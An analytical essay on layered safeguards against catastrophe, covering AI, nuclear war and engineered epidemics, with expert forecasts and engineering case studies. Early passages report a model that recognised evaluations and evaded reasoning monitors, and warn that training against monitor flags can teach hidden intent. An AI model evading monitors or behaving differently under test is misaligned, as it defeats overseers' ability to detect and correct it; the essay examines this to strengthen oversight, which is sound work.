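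In November 2026, OpenAI described its tests of GPT-6.2 Astra in a system card. According to passages that Mowshowitz quotes from it, the model showed more signs of knowing that it was being evaluated, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. These changes made both tests before release and monitoring after release less reliable. This suggests that greater general ability can weaken two different safeguards at once, though it doesn't show that the model was hiding harmful aims.

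Developers sometimes create common causes of failure themselves. Casper and Mindermann report that leading companies increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety evaluations, so people may struggle to understand and verify the oversight. The *International AI Safety Report* mentions a concern that language models favour the outputs of their own model family. If a company builds a product and its monitor from the same model, the monitor may miss the mistakes the product tends to make.

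Training can also destroy a monitor's independence. Suppose a monitor reads a model's reasoning and flags signs of bad intentions, and the developer penalises the model in training whenever the monitor flags something. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models trained to produce harmless-looking reasoning can learn to mislead. The penalty may remove the warning signs but leave the behaviour, in which case the monitor would no longer detect it.

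Several AI safeguards could fail together if someone stole a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, or if the company published them. A company can filter and monitor requests only while the model runs on systems it controls, so neither safeguard would cover copies run elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues add that people with the right skills can often undo safety training in models whose weights are public. Removing dangerous material from the training data seems to last better, because the model then never learns some of what an attacker wants.

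### Making layers more independent

Engineers distinguish redundancy (having spares) from diversity (having safeguards of different designs). The owner of a nuclear plant can buy pumps from two manufacturers in case one design has a hidden fault. Ee and colleagues point out that simple redundancy is less useful for software. A spare pump may keep working when the first wears out, but a second copy of a program has the same faults as the original.

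*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of safety in AI systems that predict how their surroundings will change, recommends safeguards that rely on partly independent observations, models and authority. That way, one corrupted sensor or faulty model can't make every layer fail. For a chatbot, this might mean checking its factual claims against records it did not produce, using a monitor that a different team built from a different model, and letting someone outside the team that wants to sell the system shut it down.

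A safeguard that works on a different principle can be worth adding even if it isn't very reliable. Suppose ten existing layers share enough causes of failure that they all fail together 1% of the time. An eleventh layer with the same causes of failure would leave the risk at almost exactly 1%. An independent layer that fails half the time would cut it to 0.5%, and one that fails 10% of the time would cut it to 0.1%. Dung and Mai therefore want researchers to favour methods with unusual weaknesses, often ahead of more reliable methods that resemble the existing ones. But an added safeguard can also do harm, so even an independent layer isn't always worth having.

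Having different organisations run the safeguards helps because many latent failures begin in management. If one company trains the model, tests it, runs the filters and decides when to release it, pressure to beat a rival can weaken all four. An outside evaluator doesn't have the same deadline. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that data suppliers, cloud companies, developers and the platforms that host models each have opportunities to manage risk. But they share little information, and outsiders have so far done little to check whether developers follow their own safety frameworks. An outside evaluator is also less independent if it relies on the developer for money or access.

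Independence can go too far if it leaves the layers unconnected. *Towards Safe World Models* stresses that an alarm is useful only if it reaches someone with the authority to act while there is still time. A monitor in one company that detects an attack adds little if nobody there can warn other companies. The layers need to exchange warnings without depending on the same data, software or decision-maker.

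Safeguards outside the model cover the most cases, since they don't depend on the model behaving well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions controls on the materials for a biological attack, such as laboratory reagents. Casper and Mindermann want companies that make DNA to screen orders worldwide and software suppliers to fix flaws faster, including in essential services. A DNA company that refuses to sell a dangerous sequence protects people whether the customer got help from a leading model, a stolen one or a textbook. Developers can also confine an AI agent to a sandbox, a closed environment from which it can't directly affect the outside world, but then it can't do some of the jobs people want it for.

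These outside measures are more independent partly because they are more specific. DNA screening helps against pathogens but not against attacks on a power grid, which call for measures such as faster software repairs. A country that relied on outside measures would need a separate set for each route, whereas a safety-trained model offers at least some protection on many routes. That is a reason to combine broad but correlated protection in the model with narrower, more independent protection around it.

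Some common causes may be impossible to remove. A large, sudden gain in ability could weaken a model's training, the tests, the monitors and human review at the same time, because people designed all of them for weaker systems. Nuclear engineers face a similar problem with the steel vessel that holds the reactor core, because independent levels of defence against its sudden failure may not be feasible. The IAEA therefore calls for several precautions to prevent that failure, including careful choice of materials, regular inspection and extra margins of safety. For AI, the closest equivalent would be to increase ability in small steps and stay well below the level at which developers expect their safeguards to stop working. Dung and Mai also argue that if safety methods share most of their failures, developers should proceed more cautiously, and political control over the pace of AI development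 could become very valuable.

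## What do experts expect from single measures and from combinations?

Nobody can count the nuclear wars or AI catastrophes that a safeguard has prevented, so researchers have asked people to estimate how much several measures would achieve together.

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 110 experts on nuclear weapons policy and 41 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. Participants first estimated how likely it was that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045, whether or not AI played any part. The median estimate was 5% among experts and 1% among superforecasters. Participants typically spent nine hours on two questionnaires and wrote more than 4,000 words to explain their answers.

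### Six policies against nuclear war

Participants then estimated how the risk would change if governments adopted each of six policies alone, and if they adopted all six together. Williams and colleagues told them to count only changes that a policy would cause. A treaty might also show that rivals were getting along, for example, but participants were not supposed to count that good news.

- **AI risk assessment:** the five nuclear powers with permanent seats on the UN Security Council agree on how to judge the risks of AI in nuclear command, and suspend the uses they judge too dangerous.
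- **Crisis communications:** every nuclear state joins a secure network that lets leaders talk directly, in pairs or in groups, even after damage to other communications.
- **Test ban:** every nuclear state ratifies the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which the UN adopted in 1996 but which has never entered into force.
- **Fail-safe reviews:** every nuclear state searches its own systems for ways they could cause a launch by accident or mistake.
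- **Fissile material treaty:** the same five powers, India and Pakistan stop making uranium and plutonium for weapons, but keep what they have.
- **End of sole authority:** the US president can no longer order a nuclear strike alone, and needs the approval of the vice president and the Speaker of the House.

The table gives the relative risk for each policy, so 0.8 means a 20% reduction.

| Policy | Median expert | Middle half of experts | Median superforecaster | Experts who expected no effect |
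|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI risk assessment | 0.80 | 0.60 to 0.96 | 0.93 | 22% |
| Crisis communications | 0.75 | 0.49 to 0.90 | 0.85 | 11% |
| Test ban | 0.90 | 0.67 to 1 | 0.95 | 39% |
| Fail-safe reviews | 0.80 | 0.61 to 0.94 | 0.90 | 22% |
| Fissile material treaty | 0.91 | 0.78 to 1 | 0.97 | 42% |
| End of sole authority | 0.90 | 0.75 to 1 | 0.97 | 28% |
| All six | 0.50 | 0.20 to 0.69 | 0.58 | 4% |

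The median expert did not expect any single policy to remove more than a quarter of the risk. Even the most popular policy, the crisis network, had sceptics, who pointed out that some states ignore the hotlines they already have, that a government could use the network to spread false information, and that better communication does not address the reasons for a war. Sceptics of fail-safe reviews argued that most of the danger comes from deliberate use and only a small part from accidents.

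People disagreed about both the direction and the size of one policy's effect. Eight per cent of experts and 11% of superforecasters thought that ending the president's sole authority would make a catastrophe more likely, because the United States would react more slowly in a crisis and its threats would be less believable. A few experts expected even all six policies together to increase the risk by upsetting a stable situation.

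The sample is limited because few participants came from Russia, China or the Koreas, and few worked in government. Williams and colleagues also acknowledge that their list of policies leaned towards restraint, although some experts believe that stronger arsenals would prevent war more reliably. Experts with more years in the field tended to expect less from the policies.

### The policy closest to a launch ban

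The AI risk assessment comes close to a launch ban, though none of the six policies is one. Under it, the five governments would examine an AI model's features, such as how often it makes errors and how easily someone could hack it. They would also examine its role, including how important its task is and how much it does without people. They would then agree on which uses of AI in nuclear command were high-risk and suspend only those.

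The policy could go further than a launch ban by keeping a poorly understood model out of early warning. But Williams and colleagues counted it as adopted once the five had a joint framework and had used it to suspend "some applications" of AI, so a suspension that covered only launch decisions could qualify. The experts may therefore have imagined different policies, ranging from little more than a launch ban to strict limits on warning and planning systems. The policy also leaves out India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

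The experts' 20% looks high compared with Oliver Guest's estimate for Rethink Priorities that AI makes nuclear war about 30% more likely. If he is right, AI accounts for 0.3 / 1.3, or about 23%, of the total risk, so a policy would have to eliminate almost nine tenths of AI's contribution to cut the total by 20%. The superforecasters' 7% fits his estimate better. Guest attributed 30% of AI's contribution to delegated launch authority, so a perfectly effective ban on such delegation would cut the total risk by 30% of 23%, or about 7%.

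This agreement is probably a coincidence, since Guest used a different period and a different definition of nuclear war. Still, citing the 20% in support of a launch ban calls for caution, because the experts were judging a wider policy and one careful estimate of AI's whole contribution is barely above 20%.

The median participant thought that making missile submarines easier to detect would not change the risk of a catastrophe, whereas Guest worries most about the exposure of hidden weapons.

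### Do the six policies overlap?

If each policy removed the same share of whatever risk the others left, the relative risks would multiply. For the median expert, that gives

0.8 × 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.91 × 0.9 ≈ 0.35

or a 65% reduction. The experts' median for all six policies was 0.5, a reduction of only 50%. The obvious explanation is overlap. Suppose a fail-safe review finds and repairs a fault that would have caused a false alarm. A telephone call between leaders can't then prevent the same false alarm from starting a war, because there is no longer a false alarm to discuss.

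Superforecasters, by contrast, seem to have expected slightly more from the combination than multiplying their medians for the six single measures would give. The product of those medians is about 0.64, while their median for all six together was 0.58.

That is possible if the policies act on different routes. Suppose one policy completely closes a route that carries 20% of the risk, and another closes a route that carries 25%. Together they remove 45% of the risk and leave 55%, whereas multiplying 0.8 by 0.75 gives 60%. The reductions add up because neither policy removes risk that the other would have removed. The superforecasters' six reductions add up to 43%, which would leave 57%, almost exactly what they forecast. The experts' reductions add up to 94%, far more than the median expert expected from the whole set.

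It is tempting to conclude that superforecasters think of the six policies as coverage for separate routes, while experts think of them as overlapping layers. But medians taken across different people don't have to multiply or add up, even when every person's own answers do. Three imaginary participants show why:

| | Policy A | Policy B | Both policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
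| Second person | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Third person | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Median | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Each person assumed no overlap and multiplied correctly. The medians for the two policies multiply to 0.25, but the median for both together is 0.5, which makes the policies look as if they overlap a great deal. If the first person had instead thought both policies useless, the medians for A and B would each be 1 and the median for the pair would still be 0.5, so the combination would look far better than either policy alone.

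The same problem appears in the real data. A 20% cut in a 5% risk is one percentage point, but the median expert's reduction from the AI risk assessment was only half a point. The only sound test for overlap would compare each participant's six answers with their answer for the whole set.

Both groups expected all six policies together to reduce nuclear risk much more than the best one alone. The experts' median estimate of the share of risk remaining was 75% with only the crisis network and 50% with all six policies. The superforecasters' median fell from 85% to 58%. If the starting risk is 5%, even halving it leaves a one in 40 chance that nuclear weapons kill ten million people by 2045. Few people would call that acceptable, so even all six policies would not be enough to make the risk tolerable.

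### The chance that governments will act

A policy can reduce risk only if governments adopt it, so Williams and colleagues asked experts how likely adoption was, first as things stood and then if a non-profit organisation received $500 million to campaign for it. Multiplying the chance of adoption by the reduction in risk if adopted gives a rough expected reduction, which this table calculates from the experts' medians.

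| Policy | Reduction if adopted | Chance of adoption | Expected reduction | Chance with $500 million | Expected reduction with the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI risk assessment | 20% | 20% | 4% | 30% | 6% |
| Crisis communications | 25% | 15% | 3.75% | 25% | 6.25% |
| Fail-safe reviews | 20% | 15% | 3% | 30% | 6% |
| End of sole authority | 10% | 10% | 1% | 20% | 2% |
| Test ban | 10% | 6.5% | 0.65% | 10% | 1% |
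| Fissile material treaty | 9% | 5% | 0.45% | 6.5% | 0.59% |

Which of the six policies ranks first depends on the basis of comparison. The crisis network has the largest effect if governments adopt it. Without a campaign, the AI risk assessment has the largest expected effect, because experts thought it the most likely of the six to be adopted. Campaign funding makes the most difference to fail-safe reviews, raising their expected reduction by three percentage points.

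These differences are too small to support firm conclusions. The products combine medians, which makes them less reliable, and the deadlines for adoption ranged from 2029 for the reviews to 2033 for the network. The superforecasters' medians are simpler to interpret because the crisis network ranks first on all three counts. Its expected reduction before any campaign is 1.5%, compared with about 0.7% for fail-safe reviews and 0.6% for the AI risk assessment. Participants in both groups also ranked the network highest when Williams and colleagues asked where they would like the money to go.

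The gap between the first three policies and the last three is more convincing. The test ban and the fissile material treaty have been stalled for decades, and experts expected them to stay stalled and to achieve fairly little even if they took effect.

One proposal outside the six had better figures than any of them. Experts on the United States and China saw a 45% chance that the two countries would hold regular, high-level nuclear talks, and expected the talks to cut the risk by 25% if they took place. That gives an expected reduction of about 11%. But only ten experts answered that question, and Williams and colleagues warn against comparing the result with those for the six.

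Adoption matters even more for the combination. If the six decisions were independent, the experts' medians would imply about a one in 700,000 chance that governments would adopt all six. The decisions surely aren't independent, since better relations between the great powers would make several of them easier at once. Even so, the halving of risk applies to a world that Williams and colleagues consider very unlikely. Governments might adopt one or two of the policies, but the researchers did not ask about smaller sets.

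Williams and colleagues also caution against using their results to judge which policy is the best value for money. They asked about wars that kill at least 10 million people, without distinguishing 10 million deaths from a billion. A policy that mainly prevented the largest wars could be worth more than its place in the table suggests.

### Two measures against an engineered epidemic

Experts were more hopeful about a pair of measures against biological attacks. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters about human-caused epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people. That threshold is well below the millions of deaths that define a catastrophe, so their forecasts also cover smaller disasters.

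The median expert put the chance of such an epidemic in 2028 at 0.3%. The median rose to 1.25% when participants imagined that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus. With two measures in place, it fell to 0.4%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's study summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, describes two safeguards. The first would require developers of the most advanced AI models to keep the models' weights private and add protections against jailbreaking, which means using tricks to get forbidden answers. The second would legally require companies in major economies to check their customers and screen their orders if they make synthetic DNA or similar material.

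Going from 1.25% to 0.4% is a relative risk of 0.32, a much larger reduction than experts expected from six nuclear policies. The measures would eliminate about nine tenths of the risk that AI had added:

(1.25 − 0.4) / (1.25 − 0.3) ≈ 0.89

If the annual chances stayed constant for ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 12% without the measures and 4% with them. Without the imagined advance in AI, it would be 3%.

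Two measures could plausibly reduce the risk this much because an amateur who wants to make influenza needs both instructions and materials, and each measure restricts one of these. The causes of nuclear war are more varied, and no pair of policies restricts something that all of them depend on. But the combined forecast of 0.4% doesn't show how much either measure would reduce the risk alone. If screening accounted for nearly all of the reduction, the forecast would be weak evidence for combining safeguards.

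The first measure would lose much of its benefit if even one developer published a capable model's weights, but screening would still work, which is a good reason to want both.

Experts who met in January 2026 reached a similar view but gave no numbers. According to the Federation of American Scientists (2026), they converged on layered defences that include safeguards and access controls for AI models as well as synthesis screening. Many were confident that governments and companies could meaningfully reduce the risk now. They also stressed that AI's contribution to biological ability is hard to measure, which makes it difficult to tell later whether a safeguard has worked.

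### Newer forecasts for AI as a whole

Forecasts about AI risk in general are less specific about remedies. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the 2026 study of 272 experts, divided AI risks into 24 areas. In 18 of them, the experts saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years if things continued as usual. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), they gave dangerous AI capabilities a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 with efforts to reduce the danger, and more than 20% without them.

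This implies a relative risk below 0.6 for mitigation as a whole, close to the experts' 0.5 for six nuclear policies. The similarity means little, because "mitigation" here could cover almost anything developers and governments might do. The definition of catastrophe is also much looser and includes any loss of more than $100 billion, even if nobody dies, so the 12% is not comparable to the 5% chance that nuclear weapons kill ten million people.

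In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a newer survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert and the median superforecaster each gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's first public release on safety grounds by 2030. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028. On 12 June 2026, shortly after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This was an abrupt step, related to restricting a first release but not quite the same. The nuclear study's low adoption figures could also soon be too low or too high.

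### Checking the forecasters

Most of these forecasts will never be clearly confirmed or refuted. Having no nuclear catastrophe by 2045 is almost as likely if the risk is 5% as if it is 1%. But the outcomes of a few related predictions are already known.

Most participants in the biological study expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting only after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Experts had said that this ability would raise the annual risk of a large epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5%.

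Another prediction erred in the opposite direction. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the result of Hong and colleagues' trial of novices in a laboratory before it was published. The median forecast was that 27% of the novices with AI would finish the core tasks, but 5.2% did. The superforecasters came closest, with a median of 16%, and the 17 virologists did worst, with 40%, though the groups were too small to prove that one was better than another.

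So forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on a difficult test and overestimated how much it would help beginners with lab work. No simple correction, such as doubling every estimate of AI risk, would have fixed both errors.

Forecasts that assume a new safeguard may exaggerate its effect, because people perhaps react more strongly to an imagined change than to a real one. Parry and colleagues' participants gave a median risk of 0.3% for a major outbreak in 2028, the same as the earlier experts had given without assuming that AI had matched the virologists. But AI had matched them by the time the participants answered, so one might have expected a figure near 1.5%. The low figure could also reflect the different mix of specialists in the two groups, the slightly different definitions of an outbreak, or the safeguards AI companies had added in the meantime.

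After learning the trial's result, more than half of the 65 people who answered a second survey changed their forecast of a major outbreak. Twenty-six lowered it, nine raised it and 30 kept it the same. The median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

Nuclear forecasts have a deeper problem because forecasters have little experience to learn from. For the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), 36 participants, including nuclear specialists and expert forecasters, estimated how imagined crises might grow, step by step, into a nuclear attack on an American state. For one crisis with China, their estimates differed by a factor of about 10²⁰. If that crisis happened once every second, one participant's figures implied that an all-out nuclear war would occur after 11 seconds on average, while another's implied a wait of more than 2,000 times the age of the universe.

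Estimates this far apart can still produce the same ranking of measures, as Jackson and colleagues pointed out about models of AI risk. Suppose a war requires five steps, with chances p1 to p5. The chance of war is p1 × p2 × p3 × p4 × p5, so cutting any one of the five by 1% cuts the total by 1%, however large or small the total is. Real crises can skip steps, which makes some steps more important than others. Even so, the three workshops produced fairly similar rankings of which steps mattered most. This is the best argument for asking about relative risk, as Williams and colleagues did in the nuclear study.

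The participants' advice did not follow from their estimates. At the later workshops, the organisers told each participant which step was most valuable to prevent, according to their estimates, and asked for one practical way to prevent it. Many struggled to suggest one, especially for the steps after the first use of a nuclear weapon. The Carnegie Endowment concluded that participants probably recommended what they would have recommended anyway.

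An expert who has favoured a crisis hotline for twenty years may also give it a generous relative risk for that reason. The 0.8 for the AI risk assessment and the 0.5 for all six policies are informed people's beliefs about what the policies do, not measurements. These estimates are most useful when experts also explain their reasons. If two experts explain that they disagree about fail-safe reviews because one thinks accidents hardly matter and the other thinks they are the main danger, they can argue about accidents instead.

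## When is it better to concentrate on a few measures?

Experts expected six policies against nuclear war to achieve more together than the best one alone, but their forecasts left out the cost of running each policy. Every safeguard uses money, skilled people and politicians' time that could have gone to another. Some safeguards also create new dangers, and may not be worth having even if they are free.

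### How an extra safeguard can add danger

After the 11 September 2001 attacks, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan (2004) warned that more guards could make the sites less secure. He described three ways redundancy can defeat its own purpose. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints his main examples.

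One danger is a hidden common cause. An extra jet engine can keep an aircraft flying if the others stop, but it can also explode and destroy them. To show the effect, Sagan assumed that 40% of engine failures wreck all the other engines as well. Let q be the chance that any one engine fails during a flight, and suppose that one working engine is enough to stay in the air. An aircraft with n engines then loses all its power with probability

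1 − (1 − 0.4q)ⁿ + (0.6q)ⁿ

The last term is the chance that every engine stops separately, without damaging the others. The rest is the chance that at least one engine fails violently. If q is 1 in 1,000, an aircraft with one engine loses all power on 10 flights in 10,000. With two engines, this falls to 8, but it rises to 12 with three and 16 with four. According to Sagan, Boeing used an analysis of this kind when it chose two engines for its 777 instead of three or more.

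In the common-cause formula for AI safeguards, extra layers stopped helping but never did harm. The formula assumes that a layer can at worst fail to stop an accident, but a redundant aircraft engine can also cause one. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) describes how the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded in July 1989. The other two engines still gave ample thrust, but fragments cut all three hydraulic systems, which were meant to back one another up. The industry had considered such a failure impossible.

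When the backups are people rather than machines, they may also relax because they know others are watching, which Sagan calls social shirking. In an AI company, the people who test a new model might search less hard for faults if they expect colleagues to catch any problem after release.

Operators can also respond to extra safeguards by taking more risk, which offsets the added safety. Sagan cites research finding that child poisonings increased after laws required child-resistant caps on aspirin bottles, because parents started leaving the bottles outside the medicine cabinet.

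Sagan explains the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger in the same way. A joint in the shuttle's booster rocket had two seals, called O-rings, so that the second would hold if the first leaked. The night before the launch, engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol worried about how the first seal would behave in the cold. Four senior managers supported a delay, then changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them of the second seal. The cold disabled both seals. Others blame political pressure to launch on time, or rules that had led NASA to accept risks nobody could prove were serious. The managers' later statements fit Sagan's explanation but don't rule out the others, since people under pressure to launch would also welcome a reason to feel safe.

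An AI company might deliberately use the added safety from better filters to release a more dangerous model. Its customers would get a more useful product, but the public might be no safer than before.

In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated adding more and more guards to a simple security system. The results supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms, including common-cause failure. The simulation shows that extra guards can backfire, but not how often they do at real sites.

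### A plate in the Fermi reactor

At the Fermi 1 reactor in Michigan, a safeguard started an accident. The reactor used liquid sodium to carry heat away from its fuel. According to Lochbaum's *Nuclear Plant Accidents* (2016), someone worried late in the design that if the core melted, molten fuel might collect at the bottom of the vessel and restart the chain reaction. The designers therefore added cone-shaped metal guides to spread the fuel out, and covered them with plates of zirconium, a metal with a high melting point.

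In October 1966, while operators were raising the reactor's power, a zirconium plate came loose and blocked the flow of sodium. Two bundles of fuel began to melt. NRC's *Fermi*, the official account, confirms this and adds that operators shut the reactor down by hand after radiation alarms sounded, that there was no abnormal release, and that the plant took three years and nine months to restart.

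Accounts differ on some details. Lochbaum's earlier article, *Meltdown Proof* (2013), puts the reactor at 50% power. Tashimo (1970), in *Outline of Fuel Melting Incident and Subsequent Work*, gives 31 megawatts of heat, about 15% of the NRC's listed limit of 200 megawatts for that core. Lochbaum's later article also gives 15%. Lochbaum reports that two plates came loose, while Tashimo mentions only one. These differences don't change the main finding, that a part meant to limit the damage from a meltdown caused one.

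The operators had warnings in June 1966, when the sodium leaving some of the fuel was 20 to 25% hotter than elsewhere, and in August, when it was 40 to 47% hotter. Workers suspected faulty thermometers and moved some of the fuel to check. The plates were intended for a complete loss of coolant flow, which engineers later concluded could not happen.

In AI, the closest equivalent might be a safeguard that needs wide access to work. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor discuss one in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). A model could better judge whether a request was malicious if it could see a lot of the user's personal data, but an attacker who took over the model could then steal that data.

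### What safety engineers reply

Safety engineers accept that backups can do harm, but few conclude that a dangerous plant should have fewer of them. Downer calls redundancy "the single most important engineering tool" for high reliability, and observes that its critics object to calculations that treat backups as independent when they aren't, but rarely to the backups themselves.

Lochbaum blames the Fermi accident on poor review. If anyone had asked what a loose plate could do, the designers could have fastened the plates better or left them out. According to Tashimo, the plant's engineers removed the remaining zirconium, which had been a bad safeguard, but also installed a new device to detect malfunctions, which they hoped would be a better one.

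Some targets are also too strict for any single device. Brewer (2009), in *The Concept of Independence in Weapon Safety*, gives the usual American requirement for nuclear weapons, which is a one-in-a-billion chance of accidental detonation over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions. Engineers can't test a switch a billion times, but they can test it enough to show that it fails less than once in 1,000 tries. Three such devices would meet the requirement if they failed independently.

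Ee and colleagues, who recommend defence in depth for AI, find that technologies protected this way tend to be complex, face uncertain threats and do great harm when they fail. Advanced AI has all three features. But complexity is also a reason to limit the number of safeguards. Downer points out that a backup needs further equipment to notice a failure and switch over, and this equipment can fail too. Giving that equipment its own backup creates the same problem again. He cites Sagan, who found that false signals from safety devices and backups in the American missile-warning system had nearly started nuclear wars.

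### When layers are a poor choice

In the online essay *When is defense in depth unhelpful*, OscarD (2025) gives several conditions under which many layers of defense are a poor use of resources. The table shows how they apply to AI.

| Condition | Where it seems to hold for AI | Where it seems not to |
|---|---|---|
| The layers fail together | Safeguards that rely on the same model or training | DNA screening and other measures outside the model |
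| A strong adversary can pass every weak layer | A hostile state, or a system far more capable than people | Accidents and unskilled attackers |
| The budget is very small | One researcher or a small charity | Governments and large AI companies |
| One measure is much better value than the rest | Perhaps epidemics, if DNA screening does most of the work | Nuclear war, where experts rated several policies about equally |
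| Extra layers make the whole too complex to check | Many filters and monitors inside one product | Separate measures, such as a crisis hotline |

Adversaries matter most for AI, because a strong attacker, unlike an accident, doesn't need the holes in the layers to line up by chance. If each of ten layers stops only attackers below a certain skill level, an attacker above that level gets past all ten, and one stronger layer would be better. Chris Leong, commenting on the essay, compared weak layers to six children standing in front of a tank.

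OscarD would prefer one strong argument that a superintelligent system is safe, with steps that people can all check, to many vague ones. But such arguments are hard to find, and even a convincing one may contain a mistake that nobody has noticed. Weak layers can still delay an attacker or raise an alarm. OscarD also worries that researchers may build many minor safeguards because the main problem, making a superintelligence do what people intend, seems too hard to attempt.

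Another commenter replied that any barrier may fail, so a plant with an excellent one should still have a second. The commenter added that nobody in safety engineering treats layers as a choice between one good barrier and several poor ones. OscarD answered that resources are limited, so funding a second barrier may mean spending less on the first. How to divide the money depends on how much protection another dollar would add at each barrier.

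### Where the next dollar should go

The marginal return of a measure is how much a little more money for it would reduce the risk. The usual rule is to fund the measure with the highest marginal return until its return falls below that of the next one.

Suppose an organisation has $50 million and the total risk of catastrophe is 10%. It can fund three measures that act on separate routes to catastrophe, so their effects roughly add up. The invented figures below show how many percentage points of risk each successive $10 million spent on a measure would remove.

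| | Screening DNA orders | Repairing essential software | Reviewing nuclear warning systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $10 million | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Fourth | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Fifth | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The first $10 million goes to DNA screening, where it removes the most risk, 1.0 points. Another $10 million there would remove only 0.5 points, so the second payment goes to software, where it removes 0.6. The next three payments go to screening (0.5), software (0.4) and finally the reviews (0.3). Together, the five payments remove 2.8 points and bring the risk down to 7.2%. Spending everything on screening would remove only 1.9 points. An organisation with just $10 million, however, should put it all into screening.

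When independent layers of protection block the same route to catastrophe, their failure chances multiply, so halving any one of them halves the risk on that route. Cutting one layer's failure rate from 50% to 25% therefore helps as much as cutting another's from 2% to 1%. A neglected layer will often be easier to improve.

Returns can also fall because another step has become the bottleneck. AI helps defenders find flaws in software, but a flaw stays dangerous until somebody repairs it. Once defenders find flaws faster than they can be repaired, extra money does more good if it is spent on repairs rather than searching.

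### Measures that only work when complete

The rule assumes that a measure's first dollars achieve the most, but some measures achieve nothing until they reach a certain size. Suppose the same organisation could instead pay for inspections of large data centres, and that covering all of them would cost $50 million and remove 4 points of risk. Anything less would remove none, because a developer who wanted to break the rules would use the data centres that weren't inspected.

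The organisation should now concentrate on inspections, which would bring the risk down to 6%, compared with 7.2% for the best mixture of the other measures. But the step-by-step rule would never choose inspections, because the first $10 million spent on them has no effect. When a measure has a threshold, the only safe method is to compare whole plans.

Concentrating is also the riskier choice. If the organisation runs out of money after $40 million, it has bought nothing, whereas the same sum spent on the other measures would have removed 2.5 points. Even a fully funded inspection system might fail, and it would need at least a 70% chance of working to match the mixture, since 0.7 × 4 = 2.8.

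Many proposals for AI have a threshold of this kind. A halt to superintelligence depends on the participation of every country that could build it, and a rule that keeps model weights private can fail if one capable developer publishes them. Other measures have almost no threshold. If a hospital repairs its computers, its patients are safer even if no other hospital does the same.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject choosing measures based on estimates of the probability of catastrophe. They write that AI risk probabilities "lack meaningful epistemic foundations", because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model of how a catastrophe would happen. They prefer policies that would still help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them turned out to be wrong. This test is sensible when nobody can compare the benefits of two measures, but several measures may pass it,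 and a government that can't afford them all must still judge which would do more.

### Attention as a budget

Political attention is often scarcer than money. A parliament can debate only so many bills in a year, and a president who meets a rival for two hours can't discuss thirty proposals. A proposal also usually needs a minimum amount of attention to have any effect, because a half-negotiated treaty binds nobody. This favours finishing a few proposals at a time.

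It also favours proposals that few people will fight. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that California's AI safety bill united its opponents in 2024, including scholars who thought the government was exceeding its authority. Sponsors of a contested bill have to give attention to answering opponents as well as persuading supporters. A launch ban requires little attention to opponents, though experts doubted that governments would adopt even the most likely of the six nuclear policies.

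Pursuing one agreement can increase or reduce the political attention available for others. A successful small agreement might create trust and interest in a larger one, or it might convince voters that governments have dealt with the problem. This influence on later agreements could matter more than the direct effect of a launch ban, because the ban probably closes only a very small route to catastrophe.

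### Does a first step lead to a second?

Organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), a campaign for international bans on the most dangerous uses and behaviours of AI, expect early agreements to help later ones, and cite chemical weapons as one precedent. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of these weapons but let countries keep them. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also banned possession and created a body of inspectors, who have overseen the destruction of all the weapons its members declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. The narrow ban did not prevent a much stronger one, but the stronger one came into force 72 years later.

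Nuclear testing is a less encouraging case. In the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain gave up nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The eventual goal, stated in the preamble, was to end all tests. Other agreements followed, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. But the United States and the Soviet Union moved their tests underground, and each carried out more after 1963 than before. A treaty to end all tests took until 1996 and has still not entered into force.

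The order of events can't show what the 1963 treaty caused. The Cuban Missile Crisis had frightened both governments the year before, and might have led to later agreements anyway. Protest against nuclear weapons also faded after the treaty. The treaty may have met the protesters' demands, but many of them were also turning to protest against the Vietnam War.

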